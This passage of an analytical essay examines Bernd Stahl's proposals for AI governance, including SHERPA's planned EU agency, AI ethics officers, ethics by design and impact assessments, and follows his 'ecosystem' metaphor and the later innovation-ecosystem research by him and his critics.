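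Machine learning, which Stahl associated with the most immediate issues, produced the rapid progress and now also raises some issues that he had put off. The word "awakening" was unhelpful because it draws attention to consciousness, which an AI agent does not need to break into a company's computers. His practical advice on responsibility has held up better. He argued that the developers of self-driving cars can use existing rules of accountability and liability, whatever philosophers decide about machines. Those rules can also be used when a company's agent attacks another company.

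### A European agency for AI

SHERPA's main proposal was an independent EU agency. During 2020, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues discussed a draft of the proposal with 13 members of the project's stakeholder board and then with a focus group of five experts, revised it, interviewed ten more experts and invited final comments. They had asked the board whether Europe needed a new regulator at all, but their article describes the resulting design without reporting how many were in favour.

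The agency would have had 13 functions, including recommending changes in the law, identifying uses of AI that should be off limits, setting benchmarks for enforcement and running an alert system for risks to life and health. If hospitals in one country found that a diagnostic program was missing tumours, the agency could have warned the authorities in all the others. It would have had mainly "soft law" powers, meaning that it could advise and coordinate but not make binding rules. A scientific committee and an advisory committee, with members from industry and civil society, would have supported it.

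Stahl and colleagues list arguments for and against creating a new agency. Regulating AI takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge, which few existing authorities have in one place. But a new agency might duplicate their work, burden small companies or come under industry influence. It might also give people false confidence that an AI system is trustworthy. The design answers some of these objections, for instance by making the agency independent and telling it to complement the sector regulators. The risk of false confidence remains, and is greater for a body that can issue opinions but cannot compel anyone to follow them.

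In *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing* (2021), Stahl favours a slightly different body, one that covers emerging digital technologies in general and gives existing regulators the expertise they lack. He argues that a body regulating all AI might become a "regulator for everything", because nobody can define AI precisely. Under his proposal, a financial regulator would still deal with an unfair lending program, but it could ask the new body how to test the program for bias. Stahl borrows much of the idea from Doteveryone, a British non-profit that had proposed an Office for Responsible Technology. In Stahl's terms, such an office would hold meta-responsibility for these technologies.

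The two proposals are close in practice, since SHERPA's agency would also have supported other authorities. They differ mainly in scope. Stahl doubted that one organisation should take on every task in Doteveryone's plan, because it could become large and bureaucratic. An agency with 13 functions runs the same risk.

The Commission's draft of the AI Act proposed a smaller body, a European Artificial Intelligence Board with a staff of five. The Commission would chair it, and the members would be the EU countries and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Stahl and colleagues objected that the board was too close to the Commission and had no permanent places for outside experts or civil society. They also noted that it lacked the alert system and the power to set benchmarks for enforcement.

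According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the final law, while the Board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum give advice. The panel and the forum resemble the committees that SHERPA wanted. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the EU did not create the independent agency at the centre of the proposal. Enforcement by national authorities is closer to Stahl's preference, although the law applies to AI as such, which he had advised against.

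These bodies are still taking shape. Stan reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, and that its evaluation unit has 36 people. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the law will not take full effect until 2028.

SHERPA called for mandatory requirements on AI with a high impact on society, whereas Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo dismisses the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 as mostly cosmetic.

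SHERPA recommended binding requirements, bans on certain uses and ways to monitor risks, and the Act contains versions of all three. This resemblance is not evidence that SHERPA influenced the Act, because many others were asking for similar things, and the European Parliament had called for an agency for robotics and AI in 2017, before SHERPA began.

### Ethics officers, standards and ethics by design

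SHERPA also wanted organisations that develop or use AI to appoint an AI ethics officer, because often no single person is responsible for ethical concerns. The officer would understand both the technology and human rights, and would advise on which systems to build or use. The role is modelled on the data protection officer, whom EU law requires many organisations to have. Stahl, who prefers the title "digital officer", points out that a data protection officer works for the organisation but has duties defined by law. So an officer at a supermarket chain could object to software that tracks its cashiers even if the managers wanted it.

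A data protection officer can tell managers that they are about to break a particular law, but an ethics officer may have only a principle to appeal to, and managers may interpret it differently. SHERPA therefore asked the EU to include the post of ethics officer in its AI legislation, but the AI Act contains no general duty to appoint one.

The Embassy of Good Science's *SHERPA Final Recommendations* also lists recommendations about knowledge, which cover education and training, security analysis, AI impact assessments and the inclusion of ethics in standards. Stahl thought that ordinary technical standards for AI should cover ethics, in addition to any special ethics standards. Engineers would then see the ethical requirements even if they never read a document about ethics.

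Ethics by design had the clearest practical result. Developers using it turn ethical principles into requirements at the start of a project and check them at each stage. The makers of the tourist system, for instance, could require from the start that visitors be able to see other routes, and test the effect on each district before launch. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* warned that the EU risked funding harmful systems because researchers in its programmes lacked ethical awareness and guidance about AI. It recommended training and guidelines for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme since 2021.

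The Commission took up this idea. According to SHERPA's website, *Shaping the Ethical Dimensions of Smart Information Systems*, Horizon Europe projects involving AI must comply with the principles of ethics by design. The website also offers the public the course that ethics reviewers took for the previous programme, Horizon 2020.

According to CORDIS, SHERPA connected its own guidelines for developers and users with the ethics by design approach of SIENNA, another EU project, and this work fed into the Commission's guidance for ethics reviews. SIENNA (2021) also published its own document on ethics by design for AI and robotics. The two projects thus helped to change what applicants for EU funding have to do, though the Human Brain Project's experience with compliance suggests that applicants may not build different systems as a result.

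## The 2021 book and AI as an ecosystem

While SHERPA was still running, Stahl was writing *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*, in which he tried to combine the project's long lists of issues and remedies into one account. He describes AI as an ecosystem of interdependent technologies, organisations, people and rules. The book has 124 pages and is free to read. He was working on it in the summer of 2020, when the *Journal of Responsible Technology* published its first editorial.

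Stahl argues that people use AI to gain efficiency, exercise social control or help humans flourish, and that human flourishing ought to be the guiding purpose. AI consists of systems within systems, and a change in one affects the others, so nobody can steer it towards that purpose as if it were a single machine. Remedies that each target one issue will not be enough, and policymakers need to consider how the remedies work together.

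### Efficiency, control and flourishing

Stahl distinguishes between using AI for efficiency, for social control and for flourishing. A delivery company that uses AI to plan its routes wants efficiency, and a government that uses it to identify protesters wants social control. A deaf student who uses it to caption lectures is closer to what Stahl means by flourishing. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, notes in a review of the book that these purposes overlap. Savings from efficiency can pay for hospitals, and people live better in a city where violence is controlled. Stahl himself calls the distinction artificial, but he still wants anyone who intervenes in AI to state a purpose, because otherwise nobody can check whether the intervention has worked.

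In the virtue ethics tradition Stahl draws on, humans can flourish only in society and by doing what they are especially equipped to do, which includes acquiring knowledge and thinking carefully about their own goals. A program that chose a woman's career, friends and holidays could therefore leave her worse off even if every choice were good, because she would no longer be deciding for herself. Stahl also likes the concept of flourishing because it leaves room for other ethical traditions, such as those based on duty, utility or care.

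### What the metaphor takes from innovation studies

Stahl took the ecosystem metaphor from research on business and innovation. In 1993 the management writer James Moore described companies as members of ecosystems that are born, expand, and eventually renew themselves or die. One of his examples was IBM, which dominated the personal computer ecosystem for a while and then lost its lead.

Members of such an ecosystem co-evolve, meaning that each changes in response to the others. AI companies train larger models because faster chips are available, and chip makers design for AI because AI companies buy so many chips. Members also cooperate with their competitors. For example, two firms might compete for the same customers while helping to write the same technical standard.

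The ecosystem's boundaries depend on who is looking. A biologist can study the whole earth or only the habitat of one frog, and a policymaker can consider AI worldwide, AI in Germany or AI in farming. Electricity is a difficult case because AI needs more and more of it, but the people who plan power stations mostly don't work in AI. Whether they belong to the ecosystem depends on how it is defined.

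With so many connections, an intervention can have unexpected effects, even the opposite of the intended one. Suppose a law makes banks explain why their software refused a loan. The banks might treat applicants more fairly, or they might discourage applications from people whose cases are hard to explain.

Stahl thinks that an intervention with a narrow target, such as the biases a program picks up from its training data, has a good chance of success but won't do much about unemployment or the unfair distribution of opportunities. He also acknowledges that most of the difficulties he describes are not specific to AI, and he regards the governance of AI as part of the governance of digital technology in general.

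### The example of an AI impact assessment

To illustrate the ecosystem metaphor, Stahl maps the people and activities involved in introducing an AI impact assessment, a structured examination of an AI system's possible effects on people and society. Such an assessment depends on several groups. If a government wanted employers to carry one out before using software to select job applicants, legislators would have to define which software counts. Employers would need information that only the software company has, and the company might regard it as a trade secret. Rejected applicants might know about effects that nobody else has noticed, so somebody would have to ask them. A regulator would need staff who could understand the results. Some employers might also switch to a simpler program that falls just outside the definition but discriminates just as much.

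Interdependence, unclear boundaries and unpredictable effects are easy to find in such a case, and Stahl takes this as support for the ecosystem metaphor. The support is modest, because an experienced civil servant could have listed the same difficulties without mentioning ecosystems. The case is better evidence for his claim that single remedies depend on other people's cooperation.

In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) examined the assessment procedures that organisations had proposed. They searched four academic databases and three search engines and wrote to 242 organisations. By September 2021 they had found 181 documents. They excluded most of these because they described using AI to assess something else, such as environmental damage, or discussed AI impact assessments without explaining how to do one. Academic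 institutions had produced 16 of the remaining 38, public bodies nine, and companies or industry bodies only five.

Most of the 38 documents divide the work into stages built around a list of questions, and in many, assessors are asked to involve the people affected. The consensus is that organisations should repeat the assessment during the system's life. Human rights are the most frequent topic. Few cover the environment, which SHERPA's experts had also overlooked, and only one distinguishes between short, medium and long-term risks.

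Some effects of AI are easier to establish than others. Stahl and colleagues describe a parole board that introduced machine-learning forecasts gradually, which allowed a researcher to compare cases with and without them. He could examine whether the forecasts changed how many prisoners the board released, which kinds, and how often the police arrested them afterwards. The effect on human dignity would be much harder to test.

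Enforcement was the biggest weakness. The documents mostly emphasise the benefits of an assessment and seldom mention a penalty for failing to do one. A company could therefore use a favourable assessment for "ethics washing", advertising its ethics to keep regulators away. Stahl and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that AI is good and only needs someone to manage its downsides. Assessors who start from that assumption may never ask whether people would be better off without the system. The researchers propose a baseline procedure that developers can follow and regulators can use as a benchmark. They see assessments mainly as a way to encourage reflection and discussion, which may be all they achieve unless a regulator can demand changes.

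### What an intervention needs

The three requirements that Stahl set for a responsible ecosystem in 2023 already appear in the 2021 book. There he derives them from the ecosystem metaphor and applies them to interventions by policymakers. He considers them necessary for success but very unlikely to be sufficient.

Policymakers should set a clear boundary by saying which places, technologies and purposes they mean. Stahl criticises the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI because it never separated AI from other technologies and even mentioned quantum computing. For the law on hiring software, legislators would have to decide whether it covers a spreadsheet that ranks applicants and whether a foreign supplier has to comply. They should also state a specific ethical aim, such as preventing discrimination, rather than promise to solve the ethics of AI as a whole.

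**Knowledge and capacity.** The people involved need to understand the technology and the ethical questions, and know how to organise a response. A database of good advice is useless unless people apply it, so a government would have to train its inspectors and pay for consultation with job applicants. Stahl also wants policymakers to explore several possible futures instead of trying to predict one. He recalls that in 1977 the chairman of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer company, saw no reason for anyone to want a computer at home. The book's own forecast about AGI is another reason to consider several futures.

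**Adaptable governance.** Stahl borrows the idea of "tentative governance" from Kuhlmann and colleagues, who recommend that authorities proceed by trial and error and treat their rules as preliminary. The law on hiring software might include a review date and a simple procedure for reversing a mistake. Policymakers should also listen to people who disagree, consider companies' incentives, and build on existing laws and regulators. Making the old and new rules work together is a task for meta-responsibility.

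The first and third requirements are hard to satisfy together. Companies know what the law requires of them when the boundary is clear, but a clear boundary soon goes out of date. If legislators keep moving it, companies lose that certainty and lobbyists get more chances to influence it. Stahl doesn't say how often policymakers should redraw the boundary.

The book suggests ways to put these requirements into practice. Stahl asks policymakers to name the technology they mean instead of "AI", find ways to measure flourishing, build up shared knowledge and involve stakeholders. He also wants an organisation to take responsibility for this work, and discusses the kinds of office and officer that SHERPA considered. His most ambitious suggestion is to make ethics part of scientific excellence. A research funder would then mark down a technically brilliant proposal if it had no plan for harm that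 the applicants could foresee. This could affect which projects scientists start, which the Human Brain Project's ethics managers could rarely do.

### Is "ecosystem" the right metaphor?

Stahl himself raises several objections to the metaphor. Oh and colleagues called it a "flawed analogy" in 2016, because natural ecosystems evolve while people design innovation systems. Stahl replies that he uses the term only as a figure of speech, and that people in an innovation ecosystem can think about its future and change it. According to Rodríguez-Romera (2025), some scholars draw the same contrast in the metaphor's favour, arguing that strategic interventions can shape innovation ecosystems, unlike biological ones.

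This reply works, but it makes the metaphor less important. People designed every part of AI but nobody designed the whole, so the comparison with nature is not absurd. But if evolution is not essential, Stahl's argument depends mainly on interdependence and unexpected effects, and general systems theory could provide both ideas. His remaining reason for using the word "ecosystem" is that business leaders and politicians already use it, which is a good reason to choose a word but not evidence for a theory. The Commission, for example, wrote of an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust".

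The metaphor can also make political choices look natural. If a few companies control most of the computing power, a reader may see them as the fittest species, when they owe their position to laws, subsidies and past political struggles. Stahl takes this danger seriously and points to social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary ideas to justify social inequality, and to the Nazis' use of it. He hopes readers who know about the danger can avoid it.

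Concentration of economic power was one of SHERPA's 39 issues, but none of the book's main suggestions would directly reduce it. Stakeholder engagement lets a small business or a warehouse worker be heard, but it does not give them the power to refuse, and Stahl recognises that powerful interests can hijack the process. His job title describes him as a critical researcher, so readers might have expected him to say more about who should lose power.

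Another objection is that a description of how a system works cannot tell anyone what they ought to do. For example, a complete account of the market for facial recognition would not show that the police should stop using it. Stahl agrees, and bases the "ought" on flourishing, specifically the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea of a good life with and for others in just institutions. People can only have a duty to do what is possible, and they can learn what is possible by studying the ecosystem.

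This answers the logical point, but Stahl admits that he switches between two ideas of ethics. When he discusses flourishing, he says what people should value, but when he lists the ethical issues of AI, he accepts whatever people regard as an issue. Some of those worries may have little to do with flourishing. Even if a worry is justified, showing who must act on it takes a further argument, because the metaphor can only identify who is able to help.

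### Can anyone measure flourishing?

Much therefore depends on the concept of flourishing, which is hard to define. Stahl discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that people need to flourish, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. He cites economists who tried to measure these capabilities and concluded that they could capture some obstacles to flourishing but not all. Ideas of a good life also vary between societies and over time. Stahl gives the example of privacy, which European law treats as a human right, whereas Chinese law protects people's data from companies but not from the government.

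He suggests three starting points for a measure: the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines data on health, education and income; the Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets for matters such as poverty and climate; and human rights, which limit how anyone may treat a person. Stahl does not expect any measure to be complete, and he asks whether it is even right to try to create one. He answers that decision-makers respond to numbers, so even an imperfect measure may be worth the arguments it causes.

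That defence is reasonable, but the proposed measures fit AI poorly. A country's score on the Human Development Index would hardly change if one employer's software rejected every applicant over fifty. Human rights are more useful here, but they set a minimum, and a person whose rights are intact may still be lonely or bored. There is also no agreed way to combine the results. Cameras on a housing estate might make residents safer but also leave them feeling watched, and Nussbaum's list does not rank these effects.

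Fondazione Bassetti welcomed the openness of the concept because it does not commit anyone to a particular way of life. However, this openness also lets almost any company claim that its product helps people flourish. The foundation recommends the book to all its readers, but its praise is not strong evidence because it had published posts about Stahl's work since 2013 and shares his commitment to responsible innovation.

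### From responsible to viable ecosystems

Stahl developed the concept further in *Responsible innovation ecosystems* (2022), an opinion paper that connects research on innovation ecosystems with RRI. He thought that innovation ecosystem research paid too little attention to ethics and that RRI could learn from that research how complex systems behave.

Mareike Smolka and Stefan Böschen took up the idea in 2023. They were dissatisfied with projects that place a social scientist in a single laboratory to discuss the wider effects of the research, because scientists also depend on companies, funders and politicians. Smolka and Böschen proposed workshops that pair people from different parts of an ecosystem, such as an engineer and a city official, to question each other about a decision at work. Participants would then use the method with their own colleagues. Companies may hesitate to join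 because they could reveal secrets to competitors.

In *Towards transformative innovation ecosystems*, Neudert, Smolka and Böschen (2024) argue that this research, including Smolka and Böschen's own work, pays little attention to whether a responsible innovation can survive outside a protected niche. There it has to cope with competitors, existing infrastructure and customers' habits. They classify ecosystems by ethical desirability and by viability.

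| Type | Strong ethical aims | Viable beyond a niche | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard niche | No | No | Michelin's run-flat tyre, which only about a dozen car models used after ten years |
| Responsible niche | Yes | No | Riversimple, a Welsh company that designed a light hydrogen car |
| Path-breaking | No | Yes | Apple's iPhone |
| Transformative | Yes | Yes | No established case |

Neudert and colleagues hope that NeuroSys, a research cluster in the Aachen region of Germany where all three work, will become transformative. The cluster develops energy-saving computer chips inspired by the brain. Its members promise sustainable computing, responsible AI and chip production closer to home, but they disagree about what these promises mean. Companies tend to resist broader changes that would reduce their profits, while some scientists worry that energy-saving chips alone amount to greenwashing.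 The cluster must also raise its share of private funding from 20% to 50% within nine years. The three researchers fear that a single company could dominate it and push ethical aims aside.

The criticism applies to Stahl's book. He tells policymakers to consider companies' incentives, but he doesn't explain how a responsible product can survive against a cheaper rival. NeuroSys also complicates his call for a central body. The cluster has no organisation to coordinate its members, and the company with the most money may be the most likely to take on that role.

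In *From Corporate Digital Responsibility to Responsible Digital Ecosystems* (2024), Stahl applied the argument of his 2023 paper on meta-responsibility to the duties that companies take on when they use digital technology.

Stahl next turned to value sensitive design, a method by which designers identify the values at stake in a technology and take them into account throughout their work. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) had drawn attention to the problem that power poses for this method. The makers of a small health app, for instance, may value privacy but cannot change the phone's operating system or the app store's rules. Stahl addressed design in such settings in *A framework for value sensitive design in socio-technical digital ecosystems*, which his research group, Responsible Digital Futures, lists among its 2025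 publications.

Stahl has since co-authored a paper with his critics from Aachen, *Categorizing realist, critical, and pragmatist perspectives on innovation ecosystems* (Smolka, Neudert and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes three approaches to the concept and makes a first attempt to apply them to AI. In the usual sense of these words, a realist believes that ecosystems exist in the world, a critic asks whose interests the concept serves, and a pragmatist asks whether it helps to solve a problem. By this standard the 2021 book is mainly pragmatist, because Stahl defends his metaphor as useful and denies that it is a scientific description, though his warning about social Darwinism is a critic's point.

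*Big tech, the state, or you?* (Stahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the ecosystem approach to a newer problem, possible addiction to generative AI such as chatbots. It considers the early evidence of harmful use and compares this use with other addictions. It divides responsibility among governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society, and gives the companies a key role because they stand to gain the most. This partly corrects the book's neglect of power, because sharing responsibility across a network no longer implies equal shares.

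Stahl and colleagues warn that companies refusing this responsibility may lose money and reputation, as tobacco and pharmaceutical companies did. The comparison may not worry them much. Tobacco companies sold cigarettes profitably for decades before having to pay large settlements, so a manager who expects to leave before then has little reason to act now.
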